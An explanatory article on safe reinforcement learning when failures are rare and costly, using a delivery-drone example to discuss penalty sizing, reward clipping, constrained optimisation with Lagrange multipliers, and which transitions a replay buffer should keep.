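# Safe reinforcement learning when failures are rare and costly: how catastrophic transitions shape what an agent learns

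## What happens when failure is rare and costs far more than success pays?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward over time. Many of the field's best-known successes came from board games and video games, where a mistake loses points. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a mistake can destroy the machine or harm people. Such mistakes are particularly difficult to handle when they are rare, because an agent may collect small rewards for thousands of steps before a single failure outweighs them all.

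Engineers face rare, severe failures in many settings. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) gave the examples of a link failing in a computer network, a gust of wind rolling over a robot on rough ground, and sudden market turmoil hitting an investment program. They counted an infrequent event as a rare event only if it also had a large effect on the agent's expected total reward. They also assumed that the agent's actions don't affect whether such events happen. When a drone flies into a power line, however, its own choices cause the failure, so they also determine how often it encounters one.

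*Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (Huang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies drones of this sort in simulated chemical leaks and wildfires. It models the danger as a hazard field, which gives every state a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means a higher probability of irreversible failure. The drones start with no information about where the hazards are. Every flight puts a physical machine at risk, so the need to operate safely, rather than computing power, limits how much data there is to learn from. Adding learners only means that more of them train on the same few flights.

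AI safety researchers took up the problem because every learning agent must sometimes try actions whose consequences it does not understand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration" as one of five research problems about accidents. It notes that a bad experiment in a video game lowers the score, while one in the real world may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. A hard-coded rule can take over when a robot helicopter gets too close to the ground, but this works only if the designers know in advance the few things that can go wrong, which the paper considers unlikely for a power grid or a search-and-rescue mission.

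### The learning loop

At every step the agent observes a state s (for a drone: position, speed, tilt) and picks an action a. The environment then produces a reward r and a next state s′. The tuple (s, a, r, s′) is one transition, the basic unit of training data. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A failure is a transition into a catastrophic state, such as the loss of the drone.

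In hazardous tasks, the penalty for one failure is usually much larger than the reward for one success. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026) includes a simulated hover task that gives 0.5 for each step at the target and subtracts 100 for a crash, with small deductions for drift, speed and tilt. One crash therefore cancels the reward from 200 perfect steps, or about four seconds of hovering at 48 control steps per second, the default in the package's examples. Losing a real drone would warrant a much larger penalty.

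The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10,000 for a crash 15 steps ahead is discounted to about 8,600. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

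The value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after each transition. It first computes the temporal-difference error (TD error), the gap between the old prediction and the value that the new transition implies:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

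Here the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the whole term drops out if the episode ends there. The method then moves the old estimate by a fraction η of that gap, the learning rate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state-action pair, visits every pair infinitely often and lowers the learning rate suitably. In a hazardous task, visiting every pair infinitely often is a problem because it means repeatedly taking the actions that destroy the drone.

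A table cannot hold an entry for every position and speed of a drone, so practical agents use function approximation. A model such as a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the values, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Learning about one state also changes the estimates for others. A crash beside one wall can usefully lower the estimate for flying close to any wall, but thousands of safe flights in the open can push that estimate back up.

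Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind on seven video games. They gave it a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the agent samples repeatedly for training. The buffer kept the most recent million frames. After each step, the algorithm drew a minibatch of 32 transitions from the buffer, with each transition equally likely to be chosen, and used it for one update. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) used the same buffer and minibatch sizes when it compared ways of sampling.

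Replay suits rare events better than learning from each transition once and discarding it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul et al., 2015) notes that replay lets an agent use a rare experience for more than one update. Replay also makes the training data depend less on the agent's current behavior. Without a buffer, an agent that has just come to prefer moving left will train almost entirely on what lies to the left.

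Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that uniform sampling treats all transitions as equally important and that a finite buffer always overwrites old transitions with new ones. In a full buffer of N transitions, each one has a probability of about 32/N of appearing in a given minibatch, and it stays in the buffer for N steps. With one minibatch per step, it therefore appears about 32 times before it is overwritten, however large the buffer is. The agent replays a crash about as often as any uneventful moment of level flight.

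The same experiments also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that one learning rate would work for all the games. As the paper acknowledges, the agent can then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. That is a reasonable tradeoff for Atari, but where one crash outweighs a thousand successes, it removes the most important information, which is how much more a crash loses than a success gains.

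### A drone with two routes

Consider a delivery drone that can take either of two routes. The long route is safe and worth 5 per trip. The shortcut pays 10 but ends in a crash with probability 0.002, or once in 500 trips on average, and a crash brings an extra loss L. Let each trip count as a single transition that ends the episode. There is then no future to discount, and the true value of a route is simply its average reward. For the shortcut this is

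Q(shortcut) = 10 − 0.002 × L

With L = 10,000, crashes reduce the average reward per trip by 20, so the shortcut is worth −10 and the drone should avoid it. With L = 2,000, they reduce it by 4, so the shortcut is worth 6 and the drone should take it. The two routes have equal value at L = 2,500.

So the right policy depends on the size of the loss, and sometimes risking a crash is worthwhile. But wrongly taking the shortcut can be much worse than wrongly avoiding it. A drone that avoids the shortcut when L = 2,000 gives up an average of 1 per trip. If it takes the shortcut when L = 10,000, it loses an average of 15 per trip compared with the long route, and it will usually have no sign of this until the first crash.

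With L = 10,000, a shortcut trip yields 10 if the drone arrives safely and −9,990 if it crashes, so no single trip yields the average of −10. Suppose the drone's estimate stands at 10 after a run of safe trips, which is 20 above the true value. Another safe trip gives a TD error of zero and leaves the estimate unchanged. A crash gives a TD error of −10,000, and with a learning rate of 0.01 that one update lowers the estimate to −90, which is 80 below the true value.

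### How long a rare crash stays out of sight

If a crash has probability p on each trip, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the shortcut and 300 trips this is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 0.55. An operator who tests the shortcut 300 times is more likely than not to see nothing wrong with it. The possible test results look like this:

| Crashes in 300 trips | Probability | Average reward, L = 10,000 (true value −10) | Average reward, L = 2,000 (true value 6) |
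|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 33% | −23.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10% | −56.7 | −3.3 |
| 3 or more | 2% | −90 or lower | −10 or lower |

No row gives the true value in either column, but the decision depends only on whether the average is above or below 5, the value of the long route. After 300 trips, an agent that goes by the averages will choose wrongly about half the time. With L = 10,000, it will wrongly prefer the shortcut if it has seen no crash, which happens 55% of the time. With L = 2,000, it will wrongly reject the shortcut if it has seen at least one, which happens 45% of the time.

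How many trips would it take to see a crash? For a confidence of 1 − d that at least one occurs, the chance of seeing none must be d or less, so (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ d. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so turns the inequality around, gives

n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − p) ≈ (1/p) × ln(1/d)

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so the requirement is about 3/p trips. The drone needs 1,497 trips for 95% confidence and 2,301 for 99%. An operator who flies all 1,497 will lose three drones on average. If crashes were rarer, the expected loss would still be about three, because the number of trips required would rise in proportion. Stopping at the first crash limits the loss to one drone but gives a very poor estimate of how often crashes happen.

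The same equation also tells how much a clean record proves. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, worked this out for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. The highest failure probability still compatible with n clean trials, at confidence 1 − d, is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = d:

p_max = 1 − d^(1/n)

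The cancer drug cisplatin, for example, causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at one dose. Only because this side effect is so common can investigators learn something about an additional protective treatment from just seven patients. If seven in a row receive it and keep their hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss under that treatment is below 31%.

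At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 3/n. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for harms that did not appear in a trial. The article warns that the rule can make an unobserved harm look more frequent than it is, so the bound should not be mistaken for an estimate. For the drone, 300 shortcut trips without a crash give an upper bound of 0.0099, or about one crash per hundred trips, which is about five times the true rate. With L = 10,000, the shortcut's expected value could then be anywhere from −89 to 10.

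The number of crash-free trips needed to show that the shortcut beats the long route also grows in proportion to the loss L from a crash. With a clean record alone, the operator must establish that p is below 5/L, which at 95% confidence takes 1,197 trips if L = 2,000 and 5,990 if L = 10,000. The shortcut is in fact the better route when L = 2,000, but the drone has only a 9% chance of completing 1,197 trips without a crash. If it does crash, the operator has to estimate the crash rate from a record that includes lost drones.

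These formulas assume independent trials with a constant failure probability, but a learning agent's failure probability changes as training changes its policy. Trips without a failure under an earlier policy are weak evidence about the current one, and an operator who counts them all equally will be overconfident.

Rare crashes are also rarely sampled from the replay buffer. If the buffer held only shortcut trips, one transition each, about 94% of minibatches of 32 would contain no crash. Crashes would be sampled even less often in flight tasks, where each episode adds many transitions. A ten-second episode in Tayal's simulator, at 48 steps per second, adds 480. At one crash per 500 such flights, about one transition in 240,000 would be a crash, and roughly one minibatch in 7,500 would include a crash.

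Rare, severe failures cause three problems. The agent sees few failures, so its estimates for dangerous actions depend heavily on luck. It abandons regions too early, because one crash can lower an estimate so much that the agent never returns to correct it. It also forgets how to avoid failures, because while it stays away from danger, safe transitions fill its buffer and eventually replace the last recorded crash.

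## How large should the penalty for a failure be?

In the drone example, L was the actual loss from a crash. A learning agent receives only the penalty that the designer writes into the reward, which can differ from L. If L is 10,000 but the designer sets the penalty at 2,000, a well-trained drone will take the shortcut.

The drone's two routes were equally good at L = 2,500. That threshold is the extra reward from a safe trip on the shortcut, g = 5, divided by the crash probability p:

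L* = g / p = 5 / 0.002 = 2,500

Rarer failures need larger penalties. If the shortcut crashed once in 50,000 trips, the threshold would be 250,000. Solving the same equation for p shows that a penalty L makes the shortcut acceptable at any crash rate below g/L. With a penalty of 10,000, the drone will take the shortcut if it crashes less than once in 2,000 trips. A designer who picks a penalty therefore implicitly picks a tolerated crash rate.

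### Crash rates that published rewards would tolerate

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, the researchers could compute the return of three imaginary trips: the car stays parked, the car arrives, or the car drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, so an agent that maximized one of them would prefer a trip that ends in a crash to no trip at all.

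They then looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If q is the probability of arriving, that point satisfies

G(parked) = q × G(arrival) + (1 − q) × G(crash)

Solving for q gives the number of completed trips per crash, q/(1 − q). Adding the half trip that ends in the crash and multiplying by the route length gives the kilometers per collision that the reward function requires. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is also a rough estimate, though a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

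All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. A practical argument for the low penalties this produces is that a beginner crashes often, so under a realistic penalty it would correctly learn not to drive, and then it would never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final policy then has to meet the intended standard, which a permanently low penalty does not require.

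### The smallest penalty that rules failure out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large a penalty must be for the optimal policy to avoid failure altogether. The paper considers deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. It calls a state irrecoverable if failure has not yet happened but no action can prevent it, as when a car is going too fast to brake before it hits a pedestrian. It assumes that failure follows within at most H steps of reaching such a state.

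In their scheme a failed agent stays in the failure state forever and receives −C at every step. Before that, an unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps. A safe action leads, at worst, to the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action is sure to have the higher value if

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

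Because the agent pays C at every step, the equivalent one-time penalty is C/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the minimum penalties are:

| Steps from the point of no return to failure | Minimum C per step | Equivalent one-time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

A long delay raises the requirement in two ways: the agent collects rewards in the meantime, and discounting shrinks the penalty.

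Most of these penalties are small compared with the drone's 2,500, because in a deterministic environment an unsafe action always ends in failure. If the shortcut always ended in a crash, any L above 5 would deter the drone. The drone crashes on only one trip in 500, so the penalty has to be 500 times as large. No penalty can rule out failure when every available action carries some risk, and raising it can only move the agent toward the least risky option.

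Thomas and colleagues used this result to build an algorithm that recalculates C from the rewards observed so far. They also tried setting C to fixed values by hand. With larger values, the simulated robots had substantially fewer safety violations but took longer to learn the task.

### What a large penalty costs

Too small a penalty is dangerous, but an enormous one makes learning difficult because it gives the return a very high variance, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose ordinary drives have returns between −1 and 1 and an accident has a return of −r. To keep the accident probability at or below p, r must be much larger than 1/p, so a probability of one in a billion requires a penalty of far more than a billion. The variance of the return grows roughly as pr², so it is even larger than the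 penalty.

For the drone, the standard deviation of the reward from one shortcut trip is

L × √(p(1 − p)) = 2,000 × √(0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 89

At L = 2,000 the shortcut is worth 6 and the long route 5, a difference of 1. The standard error of an average over n trips is 89/√n. Reducing it to 0.5, half the difference, takes about 32,000 trips, and the drone would crash on about 64 of them.

The two routes are hardest to compare when L is close to the threshold, so raising the penalty beyond that point can make the comparison easier. At L = 10,000 the standard deviation is 447, but the routes differ by 15, and reaching a standard error of half that difference takes only about 3,500 trips. However, a larger penalty always makes it harder to learn anything else on the same route. Suppose there are two ways of flying the shortcut that crash equally often, and one saves battery power worth 1 per trip.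 Estimating the value of either one to within a standard error of 0.5 takes 32,000 trips at L = 2,000 and 800,000 at L = 10,000.

*CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained method, describes the same tradeoff in deep reinforcement learning: large penalty coefficients can make updates noisier and the agent overly cautious. Researchers usually reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from every return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because accidents make the baseline equally hard to estimate.

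They concluded that safety should not depend on learning. In their system, the learned part of the policy only chooses goals, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to let go first. A planner that involves no learning then looks for a path that serves those goals and obeys fixed rules, such as staying on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars. The system handled a difficult merge in simulation, but they called this a demonstration because other researchers could not reproduce it without their proprietary software. The rules protect the car only as well as it predicts what other drivers will do.

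### How common training methods distort the penalty

Even a carefully chosen penalty can lose its effect if rewards are clipped during training. Early Atari agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which removes the difference between a small loss and a catastrophe. For the drone, the rewards of 5 for the long route and 10 for the shortcut both become 1, and a crash becomes −1. The shortcut then averages 0.996 and the long route 1, so the drone takes the long route whether L is 2,000 or 10,000. If the designer had expressed the same rewards in units ten times as large, the long route would give 0.5 and the shortcut 1. Clipping would leave both unchanged, the shortcut would still average 0.996, and the drone would take it at either value of L. The route therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of units and not on the size of the loss.

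van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, found that clipping also changed how agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with clipped rewards does not value a ghost more than a pellet, although ghosts are worth far more points. An agent that learned from the real scores actively hunted ghosts.

They also point out that the 2015 version of the Atari agent clipped TD errors to between −1 and 1. This is equivalent to training with a Huber loss, which treats small errors like the usual squared loss but grows only in a straight line for large ones, so that no single transition can pull very hard. The method stabilizes training, but it makes rare failures almost disappear from the estimate. The estimate q for the shortcut settles where the upward pull of safe trips balances the downward pull of crashes:

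0.998 × (10 − q) = 0.002 × 1

This gives q ≈ 9.998. The true value is −10 at L = 10,000, but the estimate would be 9.998 even if the crash penalty were a million. More data would not help, because the method converges to this value. The estimate would fall below 5, and the drone would choose the long route, only once the clipping limit reached about 2,500. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), non-linear transformations of the value also shrink large errors but not small ones.

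Normalization divides all rewards by the same number, their standard deviation, so a crash remains as bad relative to a success as before. But it also shrinks the small differences between rewards that the agent has to learn its task from. At L = 10,000, shortcut rewards have a standard deviation of 447, so after normalization a crash counts as about −22 and the difference of 5 between the two routes becomes 0.011. The standard deviation also jumps when the first crash occurs, which abruptly changes the scale of everything the network has learned.

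van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method called Pop-Art to deal with such jumps. Whenever it changes the scale, it adjusts the network's last layer so that all predictions stay the same. In one test, a network had to output whole numbers up to 1,023, except that every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training needed a low learning rate to withstand the huge targets and barely improved on the others. Pop-Art worked with a learning rate ten times as high and had much lower errors. But this was an easier problem than the drone's, because the input always revealed when the huge target was due. A drone entering the shortcut has no such sign of whether this is the trip that ends in a crash.

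The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it is added before or after normalization. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compared the two orders in a task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the researchers added the penalty before normalizing the sum, even the smallest penalty weight they tried, 0.01, kept the agent almost entirely out of the lava, and larger weights could add little. When they normalized the reward and the penalty separately, the agent reached the goal more often.

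### Counting failures separately

Many researchers prefer to keep safety out of the reward and use a constrained objective, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping a separately counted cost within a limit. The drone's operator might accept at most one crash per 2,000 trips, a limit b of 0.0005. The best policy is then to take the shortcut on a quarter of all trips, which earns an average of 6.25 before crash losses. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. The drone always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 2,500 and never takes it if the penalty is above 2,500. At exactly 2,500, the two choices are equally good.

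The standard way to solve such a problem uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty per crash that adjusts itself during training. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of trips, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (observed crash rate − b))

where α is a step size. Suppose λ starts at zero and the algorithm can measure crash rates exactly. The drone takes the shortcut, its crash rate of 0.002 exceeds the limit, and λ rises. Once λ passes 2,500, the drone switches to the long route, its crash rate drops to zero, and λ falls until the drone switches back. Because λ rises three times as fast as it falls, the drone ends up taking the shortcut about a quarter of the time. The operator never had to work out the threshold of 2,500, since the algorithm found it.

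Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is accountability, since anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. They also show that constraints can be easier to tune. In their experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and they tried the same 20 numbers both as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the model to within one percentage point of the target, and none of the penalties did. The closest penalty met the requirement with 74% accuracy, against 84% for the multiplier. They concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that works. The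 task was also much easier than controlling a drone, because every batch of data showed how far the model was from its target.

A penalty that works well in one task may be useless in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several fixed multipliers to find the largest that still left an agent with more than 75% of its unpenalized return. That multiplier was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that when the designer makes the cost of an unsafe state smaller, the penalty coefficient has to grow to compensate. By contrast, a limit on how often failures happen, such as one crash per 2,000 trips, means the same thing in every task.

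Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multipliers tend to oscillate and overshoot, so the agent violates the limit during training. The drone's switching between routes is a simple example, since it always takes the shortcut when λ is below 2,500. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, damps the swings by responding to the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, as well as to accumulated past violations. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a multiplier that starts too low lets the agent violate the limit while it learns, and one that starts too high slows learning.

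On four simulated robot tasks, the penalty method of Thomas and colleagues earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several constraint methods, which used multipliers or separate safety estimates, and it had a fraction of their violations. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because their method also learned a model of the environment to look ahead and the others did not. But it does show that a penalty can work well when the agent can foresee the failure.

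Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice when the designer is willing to trade one thing for another. That may be true of a cheap drone with an agreed replacement cost, but such a trade is harder to defend when the failure could kill someone.

### When failures are too rare to count

A limit on average cost can allow very bad outcomes. An average cost of 1 per flight could mean a cost of 1 on every flight or a cost of 100 on one flight in a hundred. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that a policy can also stay under the limit while often breaking the rules in a hard scenario, if it never breaks them in easy ones. If one mission in twenty is hard, a policy that breaks the rules on every hard mission still satisfies a 5% limit. The paper therefore also considers a separate limit for each scenario.

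*Saute RL* (2022) proposes including the remaining safety budget in the agent's state, with the aim of keeping almost every episode under the limit instead of just the average. Its experiments include a simulated car that must reach a goal, with costs measured during training. One of the methods in the comparison limits CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes:

| Method | Task reward | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
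|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' damping | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on CVaR | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Saute RL | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The damped multiplier lowered the average cost by almost a third, but its worst episodes were worse than those of an unconstrained agent. Saute RL nearly eliminated the costs with a small loss of reward. However, costs in this task build up over an episode, so the agent can observe its budget shrinking, whereas a drone that hits a power line uses up its entire budget in one step.

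A more basic problem is that the algorithm cannot enforce a limit on failures it almost never observes. If λ starts at zero, it stays there until the first crash, so the drone trains with no penalty until then. Later, a batch of 100 shortcut trips will contain no crash 82% of the time, and λ will fall even though the true crash rate is four times the limit. If a batch contains one crash, the measured rate will be 1% and λ will jump. Counting crashes separately removes L from the calculation, but the drone still needs about 50,000 trips, with 100 crashes, to estimate its crash rate to within 10%.

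Many systems fail far less often than this drone. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that, after training, fell about once every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a training run as long as its own, 300,000 episodes, would contain fewer than three falls. They also calculated that if one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a manufacturer would need to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that a car is worth deploying.

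Setting the cost limit to zero does not help much. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit on a standard set of safety tasks from the usual 25 to 0. Training with multipliers became unstable, and those agents never earned a reasonable reward.

Some researchers limit the probability of an accident directly. *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) suggests this for cases where a single accident would ruin the project. The limit has to apply to a fixed period, because an accident with a constant nonzero chance per step will almost surely happen eventually. A probability limit expresses the goal better than an average does, but the algorithm still has to estimate the probability.

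Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to avoid counting rare violations. They show that estimates based on counts or on CVaR become unstable when the permitted probability is very small. Their method instead uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost in all episodes. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that the probability of a cost at least t above the mean is no more than

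σ² / (σ² + t²)

An agent that often comes close to the limit can therefore learn that it is at risk before it exceeds the limit. This works if the cost is graded, like the distance to an obstacle. If the only cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a crash has probability p, then μ = p, σ² = p(1 − p) and t = 1 − p. The bound then equals p, which the algorithm has to estimate by counting crashes.

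The remaining option is to check actions before the agent carries them out. *FAITH* (2026) points out that penalties and multipliers both make safety compete with the task while the policy is learning, so an update that improves one can harm the other. A filter on actions avoids that competition and works without waiting for a crash to raise λ. But it has to recognize a dangerous action in advance, which requires either knowledge of how the environment works or data about near-failures.

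## Which experiences are useful for learning when failures are rare?

A transition is useful for training if it changes an estimate that a decision depends on. Once the drone values the shortcut at 10, another safe trip changes nothing, while a crash lowers the estimate sharply. Failures therefore seem most valuable once an agent has learned to expect success, since at the start of training it fails constantly and lacks examples of success.

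### How the data change during training

An untrained drone crashes soon after takeoff, and the crash ends the episode. If each flight lasts half a second, or 24 steps at 48 steps per second, a buffer of a million transitions contains about 42,000 crashes. Once flights last ten seconds and only one in 500 ends in a crash, a buffer of the same size contains about four.

The drone also learns less from the early crashes than from the late ones. In nearly all the early crashes, it loses control in the same way and in the same place. None involves a power line farther along the route, because the drone never gets that far. The four late crashes involve hazards that a competent drone meets, but they are scattered among almost a million transitions of nearly identical level flight.

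Huang and colleagues describe two stages of training. At first, the main difficulty is finding a policy that reliably gets the drone to its destination, so arrivals are informative. Once the drone arrives routinely, the informative transitions are those that show how to avoid the hazard.

Agents also usually explore less as training goes on, partly because random actions can damage a physical robot. Their later data then contain few actions other than the ones they already prefer.

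### Early experiments on the contents of the buffer

De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015) at Delft University of Technology were among the first to study how this narrowing affects deep reinforcement learning. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, they trained a robot controller in simulation and on real hardware, and stressed the importance of "negative experiences" far from an optimal policy. Training could fail when the data covered too few states and actions, and it did fail when all the data came from following a single policy, even a good one, without exploration. If the data never includes the results of bad actions, nothing corrects the network's value estimates for those actions, and the estimates can become too high.

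A year later, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, varied the mix directly. Their simulated controller had to move a steel ball to a set position by changing the currents in a row of electromagnets. The buffer held only the ten most recent episodes, and exploration decreased steadily. With a chosen probability, the researchers replaced a recorded transition with a synthetic one. They picked its state and action uniformly at random and simulated the result.

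Each mix was run 30 times. With no synthetic transitions, performance began to fall after about 1,500 episodes because the buffer no longer held enough variety. With only synthetic transitions, the controller handled unfamiliar starting positions somewhat better but did significantly worse on the task it was training for. An even mix gave the best final results on both.

A real robot cannot place itself in random states, so the group added a second buffer that overwrote transitions from the most crowded regions and kept those from rarely visited ones. Taking a quarter of the training data from this buffer worked better than using only recent data. A buffer that kept the transitions with the largest TD errors did worse than one that kept the most recent, probably because it discarded transitions the network predicted well at the time. When those predictions later got worse, the data needed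 to correct them were gone.

de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, showed that the best mix depends on the task. They compared two strategies on the magnet task and on a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. One strategy kept all 400,000 transitions and used prioritized replay, which draws transitions with large TD errors more often. The other kept only the last 50 episodes and sampled them uniformly. Prioritized replay from the full buffer was much better on the pendulum and much worse on the magnets.

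The pendulum can swing up from either side. A controller trained on recent data lost its skill on the side it was not using, and when it later switched sides, it eventually failed to balance the pendulum at all. In the magnet task, the force on the ball changes sharply with position, so the controller needs very accurate values where the ball travels. Fitting old data from elsewhere seems to have reduced that accuracy, and larger networks did not solve the problem.

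In these later experiments, synthetic random states worsened performance on the magnet task, although an even mix had helped in 2016. One possible reason is that exploration now never fell below a tenth of its initial strength, so the recent data stayed somewhat varied without them.

de Bruin and colleagues also found a weakness in using TD error to pick out useful data. When they added sensor noise to the pendulum task, the method favored noisy transitions. The average error in the measured position was about 17% higher when TD errors determined both what the buffer kept and what the agent replayed than when they determined neither. With noise, prioritized replay consistently did worse than uniform sampling. For a drone, a faulty sensor reading can likewise produce a large TD error without revealing any hazard. The researchers concluded that no available selection method worked in every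 situation, whether it went by age, TD error or the amount of exploration.

Researchers have continued to look for ways to replay more varied experiences. *Efficient Diversity-based Experience Replay for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, scores each trajectory by the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its states. The less the states resemble one another, the larger the determinant and the more often the agent replays that trajectory. However, a varied trajectory need not be dangerous, and mistakes in the Delft tasks had minor consequences. These experiments show that a buffer needs contrasting experiences, but not how much of that contrast should come from catastrophic failures.

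### Drone teams with a fixed supply of flights

In the simulated tasks of Huang and colleagues, the hazard field determines how likely the drone is to be lost at each step. A loss adds one transition that may be informative, but it ends the flight, so the agent collects no more transitions from it. The agents maximize ordinary reward, with no separate limit on failures.

The training method is a form of federated learning, in which several learners train copies of a model and share their updates. The drones form clusters, and in each round a few drones from each cluster fly and store their transitions in the cluster's buffer. K learners then each use prioritized replay to draw a minibatch of b transitions from that buffer. The cluster averages their updates, and a central server averages the clusters' models. The number of new transitions per round does not depend on K.

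The two simulated tasks involve drones flying near a chemical leak and a wildfire. Danger from the leak depends mainly on the drone's position relative to the source, while danger from the wildfire depends on both position and velocity. The drones control their acceleration and have a lot of momentum, so hovering too long or turning too late can be fatal.

The researchers called a transition a key experience if it helped the policy overcome the main obstacle at that stage of training. In the leak task, drones soon learned to reach the destination, and most key experiences were corrections or avoidance of the hazard. In the wildfire task, interceptions remained difficult for most of training, and most key experiences were successes or near-successes. The researchers applied these labels after the fact, using different criteria for each task and stage, and the labels were not given to the learning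 algorithm.

Three measures describe what the learners replayed. The union coverage ratio (UCR) is the share of all draws in a round that were distinct transitions:

UCR = number of distinct transitions drawn / (K × b)

The UCR is the fraction of drawn transitions that are distinct. If eight learners draw 32 transitions each and 128 of the 256 are distinct, the UCR is 0.5. Increasing the minibatch size from 8 to 256 reduced the UCR by more than 60% on average, and increasing the number of learners from 8 to 64 reduced it by less. Part of such a drop follows from the limited size of the buffer. If 64 learners draw 256 transitions each from a buffer of 10,000, they make 16,384 draws, so the UCR cannot exceed 0.61 under any sampling rule.

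The key enrichment ratio (KER) measures whether key experiences are more common among the transitions with high TD errors that prioritized replay favors than in the whole buffer. Despite its name, it is a difference:

KER = share of key experiences in the high-error subset − share in the whole buffer

The key TD contribution (KTC) is their share of the total TD error in the high-error subset:

KTC = sum of |δ| over key experiences in the subset / sum of |δ| over the whole subset

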